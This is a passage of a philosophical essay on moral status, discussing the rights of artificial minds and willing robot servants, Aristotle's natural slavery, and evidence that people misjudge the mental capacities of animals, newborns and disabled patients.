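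They add what they call a slippery-slope argument *for* the rights of artificial beings. Suppose a surgeon replaces a small damaged part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that contributes exactly the same to her psychology. She keeps all her rights. The surgeon could repeat the operation until nothing natural was left, and she would apparently still have them.

This inference differs from the one that fails for baldness, where each lost hair makes a small difference and the differences add up. The operations are stipulated to make no difference to the woman's mind or relationships, so there is nothing to add up. The argument is weakest at this stipulation, because if consciousness depends on living tissue, hers might fade as the operations continue, and then nobody could replace all of her brain while keeping her mind the same.

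Others object that artificial beings stand outside our species or our circle of concern. Schwitzgebel and Garza ask readers to imagine artificial people who live among us without knowing they are artificial. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be "a cruel moral mistake" for friends who found out to demote them. Most readers will probably agree, but perhaps because of the friendships. An artificial person on her first day, whom nobody knows, is a harder case, but an abandoned newborn has no friends either, and people don't usually think this lowers her status.

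### Relationships, lost chances and creators' duties

The philosopher Mary Anne Warren argued in *Moral Status* (1997) that a being's relationships can raise its status above what its own properties give it. A family dog could have a higher status than a stray with the same mental capacities. McMahan's reply to Kittay also applies here. The family owes its dog meals and walks, but other people don't have to give the dog's pain more weight than the stray's.

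If affection raised a being's status, beings that nobody loved would rank lowest, and they already have the fewest defenders. A hostile majority could also keep a group's status low by refusing to befriend its members. It is much safer to treat relationships as a source of additional duties than as a reason to give outsiders' interests less weight.

Kagan's *modal personhood*, the idea that it matters whether a being could have been a person, seems incompatible with the ontogeny principle. Suppose an engineer builds two artificial minds that turn out exactly alike, each about as capable as a dog. She designed one as a pet. She meant the other to be a person, but a power failure damaged it during construction. Kagan's idea seems to give the damaged mind a higher status, although the two differ only in their history.

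Kagan's view has some merit, because the damaged mind has suffered a misfortune that the pet hasn't. That could justify repairing it first, but it is a poor reason to care more about its pain if both minds are hurt. It is also unclear what a being could have been. The engineer might have been able to turn the pet into a person by adding memory, but the result might have been a different being.

Creating a being can give the creator duties toward it. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a man who builds a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000. It costs him $10 a month to maintain, and after two years he decides to switch it off and spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot complains, he tells it to be grateful for the life he gave it. They compare him with a couple who give their child eight happy years, then painlessly kill him because they would rather buy a boat. The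 parents could also say that the child wouldn't have existed on any other terms, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

The excuse that a being owes its existence to its creator resembles the argument that eating bacon does pigs a favor. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure whether it justifies killing a steer that has lived well, but they reject it for beings with minds like ours. They think creators owe such beings more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children.

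For this reason, Schwitzgebel and Garza hesitate to accept the ontogeny principle. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky also say creators can have special duties to their creations. A creation's origin then matters because of what its creator did, and gives nobody else a reason to care more about that being than about others like it.

### Is personhood more important than sentience?

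Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that equal standing comes from being a person, not from being sentient. They draw on Rawls's later political philosophy, which defines a person by two "moral powers". One is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and the other is the capacity to form a view of what to pursue in life. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling anything, so a system without experiences could in principle be a person and have claims of its own. They don't think any existing system has the two powers, or that future ones will develop them unless someone deliberately builds them in.

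They worry that focusing on sentience would overlook some of what artificial persons are owed. A prisoner, for example, has claims to a fair trial and a say in his own life, and his jailer can't satisfy these by keeping him comfortable. They also say that everyone agrees pigs are sentient, but that this does little to help pigs.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks ethics is only about managing pleasure and pain, but it doesn't show that personhood can replace sentience. If nothing could ever feel good or bad to a system, it is hard to see what it would lose when someone frustrated its plans. The personhood standard could also exclude some humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote Rawls as treating the two powers as *necessary* for full and equal membership in society, and a woman with a profound disability may never have either. Rawls was discussing political justice, not how much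 her pain matters, but a state that took this requirement literally could deny her a good deal.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively recommend accepting artificial persons without giving them the same rights as human ones. An artificial person might need different protections because it continues to exist under different conditions. Different protections needn't imply a ranking, just as a fish's lack of a vote doesn't. But when one group has decided what another needed, the different treatment has often been worse.

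### Aristotle's natural slave

Aristotle's theory of natural slavery, in the *Politics*, is the classic attempt to justify a being's function by its capacities. He called a slave a living tool. He thought natural slaves could follow reasoning but couldn't deliberate, and he claimed that slavery benefited them as well as their masters.

Even if Aristotle were right that some people can't deliberate, it would follow only that they need help with decisions, not that they should work for the person who helps them. Modern courts appoint guardians for adults who can't manage their own affairs, and a guardian who made his ward clean his house without pay would be abusing his position.

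Aristotle also had trouble identifying natural slaves. He admitted that war had enslaved people who weren't slaves by nature, and elsewhere in the *Politics* he recommended promising slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense if they are better off with masters. A master who makes every decision for his slaves can easily conclude that they are incapable of deciding for themselves, when they have only lacked practice.

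An assigned function is an even worse reason for low status when it isn't tied to the being's capacities. If a farmer's plans for a hen could lower her status, anyone could justify using a being just by deciding to use it. The Ecuadorian court reasoned roughly this way about domesticated animals. The Nazis made the same mistake when they called people the state had no use for "useless eaters".

### Beings who want to serve

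Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. A mindless shuttle avoids the moral problem of slavery, but an artificial servant with a mind like ours would bring it back. Joanna Bryson argues that we should avoid building such a servant. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she writes that robots should be "built, marketed and considered legally as slaves", and Schwitzgebel and Garza explain that she wants people to build only robots simple enough for this to be harmless.

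Other philosophers ask what would be wrong with a more sophisticated servant that enjoyed its work. Mark Walker (2006) imagined robot nannies who long to look after children, and thought that using them would still be a form of slavery. Petersen (2007) disagrees in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He says that a slave has to work against his will, but engineers could design a robot that finds freshly laundered clothes as rewarding as people find sex, so nobody would be forcing it to do the laundry. Labradors already love to fetch, partly because people bred them to, and it seems unkind to stop them.

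The usual objection is that it would then be acceptable to engineer humans who love drudgery, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen finds it surprisingly hard to explain why that would be wrong. A Kantian might say that a human launderer is a mere means to other people's ends, but clean laundry is also the launderer's own end. An Aristotelian might say that humans have a natural way to flourish, but robots have no nature apart from their design. Petersen also argues that the launderer has not been deprived of a better life as a philosopher, because the choice is between creating this contented launderer and creating no one.

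Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, gives the most careful reply. He considers servants who are happy, free to leave, and never asked to do anything immoral. They have only ever wanted to serve. He argues that creating them still impairs their *autonomy*, roughly their ability to govern themselves.

One of Bales's arguments is that all the servants' aims come from someone else's. A servant vacuums because its owner wants a clean room and cooks because its owner wants dinner. Bales compares the servant to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She gladly buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he prefers, but she doesn't seem to recognize that her own wishes matter as much as his. The servant is worse off in this respect, since the wife has some wishes of her own.

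Bales's other argument concerns how the servants came to want to serve. He borrows an example from Alfred Mele in which Ann and Beth are graduate students. Ann is naturally industrious, and Beth isn't until a dean secretly hypnotizes her into wanting to work just as hard. The two women now have similar desires, but only Ann's seem to be her own. Bales objects to a creator shaping a being's desires to suit himself, because this treats the being as a tool. He doesn't object to every outside influence, since everyone's desires have causes.

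The argument about what servants want applies best to those who live to please, and less well to Petersen's robot, which loves clean laundry no matter who wears it. For that robot, Bales has to rely mostly on the creator's motive, and a selfish motive isn't always enough to wrong someone. Farmers have often had children partly for help on the farm, and this doesn't wrong a son whose father lets him become a teacher. But Bales's servants can't grow into anything else, and he accepts that their autonomy might be safe if they had many other desires. So the creator's main wrong may be closing off every other life rather than hoping for help.

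Petersen could still ask how anyone is harmed when the servant's only alternative was never to exist. Bales answers that an act can wrong someone without leaving her worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier wrongs her even if she enjoys the meal. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which is wrong even if the child's life is better than never existing. These cases show that an act can be wrong even if it leaves no one worse off, but they don't show that creating a servant who happily does laundry is nearly as bad as selling a child, who would presumably come to hate being a slave.

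### Whether willingness removes the wrong

Willingness removes some of what made historical slavery terrible, because nobody needs to beat or chain a servant who loves the work. But people normally respect a worker's consent because it is her own judgment about her life. When the employer has installed that judgment, we learn little from it except that the employer got what he wanted.

Willing servants also reveal a gap in the idea of equal consideration, which governs how to weigh existing interests but not which interests to create. An owner could give his servant's interests the same weight as his own because he has made sure that the servant wants only what the owner wants. The same problem arises with animals. The philosopher Paul Thompson has discussed a strain of blind hens that seem to mind crowding less than other hens. A farmer who switched to them might reduce suffering by fitting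 the birds to their cages rather than improving the cages.

Kind treatment may not be enough either. An essay published by Technology and Society explains the view of "neo-republican" philosophers that servants are unfree even under the best master, because he could change his mind at any time. Bales's servants are free to leave, but that answers the objection only if the freedom is real. A servant designed never to want to leave would never use that right, and nobody would notice if it disappeared.

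Everything so far assumes that the servants always wanted to serve. Petersen agrees that it would be wrong to give servile desires to someone who already exists and doesn't want them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an artificial mind, Emma, whose creators can't make her wholeheartedly endorse her servitude from the start, so they consider reshaping her values afterward. The distinction between creating a mind and altering one may be hard to apply to trained systems. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that training might resemble educating a child, but that it is also part of how such systems come to exist. It may therefore be impossible to say when the creating stopped and the altering began.

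### Having a job and counting for less

Serving someone doesn't by itself make a being less worthy. A night nurse has to come when her patient rings, and he has no such duty to her, but if they both have a toothache, hers matters as much as his. But if the hospital refused to treat her injuries because nurses are there to serve, it would be using her role to give her interests less weight, not just to set her duties during her shift.

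The difference is clearest when a servant is hurt, wants to leave or is no longer useful. Petersen permits robot servants, but with conditions that protect them in these situations. Nobody may own a robot person, and one that no longer wants to do laundry may leave. If cheap disposable clothes made laundry unnecessary, people couldn't simply deny the robot the work it lived for. Switching it off would raise the same questions as human euthanasia. A family that accepted these conditions would have serious duties to its robot.

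Many people may want sentient AIs to serve them without accepting duties towards those AIs. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which Americans said that sentient AIs deserve respect but should remain subservient. These opinions are compatible if subservience means a job with limits, but not if it means that the AI's interests must always give way. Petersen himself recommends a wide margin for error, because anyone who could get free help with the laundry would have a strong incentive to believe that the helper was happy.

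## Can we trust those who judge other beings' capacities?

The owners of a laundry robot aren't the only judges with something to gain. A farmer gains by believing that a hen hardly minds her cage, and a hospital manager who is short of beds gains by deciding that an unresponsive patient isn't aware of anything. Such cases give the slippery-slope argument its strongest remaining form, which applies even if the capacities view is right in principle:

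1. Differences in capacity justify some differences in treatment.
2. Somebody has to judge what each being's capacities are.
3. The judges often gain from a low verdict, and the beings they judge usually can't contest it.
4. Verdicts will therefore tend to be too low, and people will do things to these beings that an accurate verdict would rule out.
5. The more people come to depend on a practice, the more they gain from the low verdict that permits it.

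Kagan could accept every step, because the argument doesn't depend on a hen's pain counting as much as a person's. A legitimate distinction must rest on a real difference, and the argument gives reason to doubt only that people with a stake in the answer can tell which differences are real. Step 5 makes the argument a slippery slope, because each use of a being gives people another reason to hold it in low regard.

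### What meat eaters think a cow can feel

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, tested whether people see less of a mind in an animal when they are going to eat it. They first asked 71 Australian students, eight of them vegetarians, to rate 32 kinds of animal on ten capacities, such as pain, memory and planning. The meat eaters were more willing to eat the animals they thought had less of a mind (r = −0.42). This correlation alone doesn't show bias, because people may simply avoid eating animals they believe have minds.

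In the second study, 66 meat eaters saw a picture of a cow or a sheep in a field and read that it would move to another paddock. A few minutes later they saw the other animal and read that it would be killed and sent to supermarkets as meat. They rated both animals for 15 capacities on a seven-point scale. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with 959 Americans. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) reports two similar studies in which people first chose a meat dish to cook that week.

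| Study | People | Rating of animal left to graze | Rating of animal going to slaughter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues | 66 | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 232 | 4.98 | 4.86 | 0.12 |

The drop is small but consistent. In the original study, the animal bound for slaughter always came second, so people might have given it lower scores because they were getting bored. However, Tan and colleagues varied the order in their first study and found no sign that it mattered. Bastian and colleagues also tested 57 vegetarians, whose ratings hardly differed (5.06 and 5.07). In the second study by Tan's team, a written reminder of slaughter had no clear effect by itself, but a picture of it did. The difference between the two could easily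 be chance.

The third study by Bastian's team is the most direct test of motive. 120 students who were willing to eat meat rated the mental capacities of a cow or a sheep. They then wrote an essay on how meat from the other animal gets to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Those who expected to taste the meat then rated that animal lower than they had rated the first one (4.03 against 4.31). Those who expected an apple rated the two animals about the same (4.38 against 4.40). Both groups had been thinking about where meat comes from, so the most likely explanation is that people about to eat an animal prefer to believe its mental capacities are weaker. Unfortunately, Jacobs's team didn't try to replicate this study, the most important one.

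In an earlier experiment with less clear results, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave people dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about a cow (*The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, 2010). Eating beef lowered the moral status they gave the cow but affected their view of her mind only indirectly.

A bias of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale is too small to explain factory farming. Jacobs's team also found that people who thought animals in general had more of a mind were hardly less willing to eat them (r = −0.06). But a small bias can decide a borderline case, such as whether an assessor places a patient just above or just below a threshold.

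Correcting the bias may not help much either. *Inhuman animals* (Gradidge, Alcañiz-Colomer and Loughnan, 2023) reviews experiments in which people read convincing evidence that pigs are intelligent and sociable. The readers believed it and raised their estimates of pigs' minds, but they cared no more about pigs than before. Other research in the review found that people avoid information about the minds of farmed animals. Pig farmers were an exception to the usual tendency to play down pigs' minds. No study in the review followed people for years to test step 5's prediction that each low verdict makes the next one lower.

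### Operating on babies without anesthesia

Until the late 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anesthesia. In 1985, doctors in Washington, D.C., operated on the heart of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby, after giving him a drug that paralyzed him but did not relieve pain. His mother learned this only after he died, and her protests made the practice widely known.

*Babies Don't Feel Pain* (Chamberlain, 1999) blames "ancient prejudices and scientific dogmas" for a century of such treatment. Chamberlain writes as a campaigner who also opposes circumcision and many routine obstetric procedures, but he is right that the belief that babies don't feel pain lasted a long time. *Infant Pain Denial* (Fernández-Fontecha, 2025) traces this belief between 1890 and 1950 through pediatrics, behavioral psychology and the child study movement, and finds that rivalry among these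 disciplines shaped what each claimed about children's pain.

Doctors withheld anesthetics from newborns partly because the drugs could kill a very small or sick baby. Many also thought that a newborn's nerves were too immature to carry pain properly, that crying and flinching were reflexes, and that a baby wouldn't remember the operation. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published a trial with 16 premature babies who needed heart surgery. All of them received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and half also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had much larger hormonal stress responses and more complications after surgery, so the painkiller seemed to make the operation safer.

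Anand and the anesthesiologist Paul Hickey reviewed the evidence in the same year and concluded that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to newborns as to older patients (quoted in Harvard Medical School's *The Long Life of Early Pain*). Clinicians later noticed psychological troubles in adolescents and adults who had surgery without anesthesia as infants. These people had also been unusually sick babies, so the pain may not be the only cause.

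### Bias and honest ignorance

The surgeons were mistaken, but they don't seem to have been biased the way someone about to eat roast beef is. They gained little from a baby's pain and badly wanted the baby to live. Babies' pain is also hard to measure. According to KQED's *How Babies Experience Pain Is a Mystery and That's a Problem*, researchers now combine several behavioral and physical signs into a score, and some record brain activity directly.

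One way to tell bias from ignorance is to keep the evidence the same and change what the judge has to gain, as Bastian's team did with the roast meat and the apples. Historians can't run that experiment on surgeons of the 1970s, but they can ask whether the surgeons demanded as much evidence that babies don't feel pain as that they do, and whether they changed their minds when better evidence arrived. Doctors who dismissed every scream as a reflex made it impossible for a baby's cries to count as evidence of pain. But the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended anesthesia for newborns in 1987, the year of Anand's trial, and such a quick change suggests that the profession wasn't simply unwilling to know.

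Ignorance can also be convenient. Researchers published very little about pain in newborns between 1965 and 1985, and nobody had to lie about it while so few people were studying it. Babies suffered just as much whether their doctors were biased or merely wrong, but the two problems need different remedies, because a judge with nothing to gain can still make the same mistake as everyone else.

### Misjudging disabled patients

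Doctors make similar mistakes about people with severe brain injuries. In 2009 Caroline Schnakers and her colleagues used a standardized scale to examine 44 patients whose medical teams had agreed that they were in a vegetative state, awake but unaware. They found signs of awareness in 18 of the patients, or 41 percent. Behavior can also fail to reveal awareness. A 2024 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recorded brain activity in 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands. When researchers asked them to imagine moving, the recordings showed a response in 60 of them, or one in four.

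People also misjudge what disabled lives are like. In a 1994 survey by Kenneth Gerhart and his colleagues, only 18 percent of emergency staff thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 percent of people with such an injury said they were glad to be alive. The second figure probably somewhat overstates how well people adjust, since those who most wanted to live may have been more likely to survive and answer, but that can hardly explain a 74-point gap. In a 2021 survey by Lisa Iezzoni and her colleagues, more than four in five American doctors said that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people.

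A paramedic who thinks paralysis is worse than death gains nothing from believing it. She probably imagines the day of the accident and everything she could no longer do, and forgets that people find other things to enjoy. Her mistake is honest, but others can base policy on it. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing medical treatment, partly because the state had ranked treatments with the help of a telephone survey about how bad various disabilities would be.

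### When people credit a being with too much

People can also overestimate others' capacities, and love can cause such mistakes as easily as greed. In the early 1990s many parents and teachers adopted *facilitated communication*, in which a helper supports the hand of a person who can't speak while that person types. People thought to be profoundly disabled seemed to produce fluent sentences. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and his colleagues showed pictures to 12 people with autism and, separately, to their helpers. When the two saw different pictures, the typed word never named the one the disabled person had seen, but it sometimes named the one the helper had seen. The helpers had been writing the messages without realizing it. Some messages typed this way accused parents of sexual abuse, and families lost their children for months as a result. The helpers' sentences also took the place of whatever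 the disabled people were trying to express.

Caution can therefore cause harm. Suppose researchers could test a new burn treatment on 1,000 crabs. If crabs can feel pain, each would suffer two units of it. Developing a test without crabs would take another year, during which 100 patients would each suffer ten extra units.

If crabs certainly feel pain, the test causes 2,000 units of suffering and prevents 1,000, so someone who gives equal weight to equal pain should oppose it. If the chance that they feel pain is 30 percent, the expected suffering is 0.3 × 2,000 = 600 units, and the test should go ahead. Anyone who treated the crabs as certainly sentient, just to be safe, would make the patients suffer 1,000 units to prevent an expected 600. (Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one being for another's benefit might refuse anyway.)

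The researchers should run the test only if their estimate is below 50 percent. If their wish to run it has lowered their estimate from 60 percent to 30, they will go ahead when they shouldn't.

*Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* describes a rescuer who can save either a human or a being with far greater mental powers, and who doesn't know whether that being has a higher moral status or the same one. The chapter argues that she should save the other being, because this isn't wrong if the two are equals, while saving the human would be wrong if the other being's status is higher. But if they are equals, this cautious rule leaves the human to die because the rescuer is uncertain, when tossing a coin would have given each of them a chance.

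### Better judges and better standards of evidence

One remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude a being. Surgeons in 1980 couldn't have proved that newborns felt nothing, so this rule would have protected the babies, except perhaps those too ill to survive an anesthetic. But nobody can prove that wheat feels nothing either, so the rule has to require some evidence of sentience first, and somebody has to decide how much is enough. The rule also doesn't help a hen if people admit that she feels pain but give her pain a tenth of the weight of a human's.

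Independent assessment is a better answer to bias. A doctor who has no say over beds could examine the unresponsive patient, using a standard scale the hospital chose in advance. This protects patients from managers with something to gain, but it wouldn't have protected babies when almost the whole profession shared the mistake. Independent judges of cows are also hard to find, because nearly everyone eats meat and vegetarians may have their own reasons to think highly of animals. In Bastian's second study, the vegetarians rated grazing animals about three-quarters of a point higher than the meat eaters did, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

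In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that once there is evidence of a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, people should take precautions proportionate to the risk rather than wait for certainty. He would let panels of ordinary citizens decide what is proportionate after experts have explained the science. Birch earlier led a review of more than 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and Britain then included these animals in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022.

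Birch's approach suits the crab case because it allows for a 30 percent chance without treating it as zero or certain. It protects unresponsive patients and unfamiliar animals long before anyone can settle what they feel. But it leaves out beings nobody has studied, and it is hard to apply to artificial minds because the usual evidence may mislead. A panel of citizens who enjoy crab may also find that only precautions requiring very little sacrifice are proportionate. The 2022 Act requires ministers to respond to a committee's reports on animal welfare, but it doesn't forbid any particular treatment of crabs.

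### Making less depend on the verdict

A society can also limit the damage done by mistaken judgments of capacity. John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that equality could rest on a *range property*, which a being either has or lacks even though the underlying ability comes in degrees. In his example, all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, though some are nearer the center. Similarly, everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a plan of life would have equal standing, however much they differed above that minimum.

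This protects most people from grading, because an official has only one low threshold to check. It does much less for anyone near or below that threshold. Rawls counted infants as equals because they will normally develop the capacity, but he admitted that people who permanently lack it "may present a difficulty" and did not pursue the point. Officials might also choose which capacity to test. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* lists philosophers who have made full status depend on the ability to will, to plan for the future, to be self-aware or to care. A man with dementia who can no longer plan a week may still care a great deal about his wife, so his status could depend on which test officials choose.

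Rawls's circle doesn't explain why having more of the capacity shouldn't raise a person's standing, which was Kagan's problem of normal variation. Ian Carter, in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), answers that respecting people involves refusing to look into their abilities, which he calls *opacity respect*. A polling clerk who assessed each voter's intelligence would insult them all, even if she was accurate and let everyone vote. Carter argues that once people are above the minimum, the state should decline to measure how far above it they are.

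This is a better reason for equality than Kagan's, since it would still hold if a brain scan could grade people perfectly. But somebody has to assess each person at least once to see whether they meet the minimum, and the argument doesn't protect those who don't. Doctors and teachers also can't do their jobs without examining people's abilities, and the 18 patients in Schnakers's study needed somebody to examine them more closely.

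The most drastic remedy is a *fixed rule that forbids case-by-case grading*, as Carruthers proposed for all human beings. Such a rule protects people whom a range property leaves out. It also guards against both bias and honest error, because officials cannot take away the basic rights it secures based on their opinion of a patient's mind. The UN committee on the rights of disabled people took a similar position in 2014, when it told governments to stop using tests of mental ability to take away people's right to make legal decisions, and to offer help with decisions instead. Critics reply that a man in a severe manic episode could then give away his house, and others would have to accept this as his choice. A fixed rule therefore fails to protect people who need someone to step in.

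Carruthers's rule also leaves out every animal, but a fixed rule can protect animals. British law on animal experiments covers all living vertebrates other than humans, so a researcher can't escape it by deciding that a particular mouse doesn't feel much. But people who stand to gain from a rule may help write it. In 2002 the US Congress, with the support of research organizations, excluded rats, mice and birds bred for research from the Animal Welfare Act. Rats and mice make up the great majority of mammals in American laboratories, and there was no serious doubt that they could feel pain.

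A compromise would let assessments add to a being's protection but never reduce it below a fixed minimum. A doctor could then test an unresponsive patient to find a way of communicating with her, and she would still get food and pain relief if the result was bad. This would remove much of the incentive to judge a being's capacities as low, but not when two patients need the same ventilator, because giving one priority means the other may go without. The hospital could draw lots, but it would then sometimes give the ventilator to a patient who can't benefit much and let one die who could have recovered.
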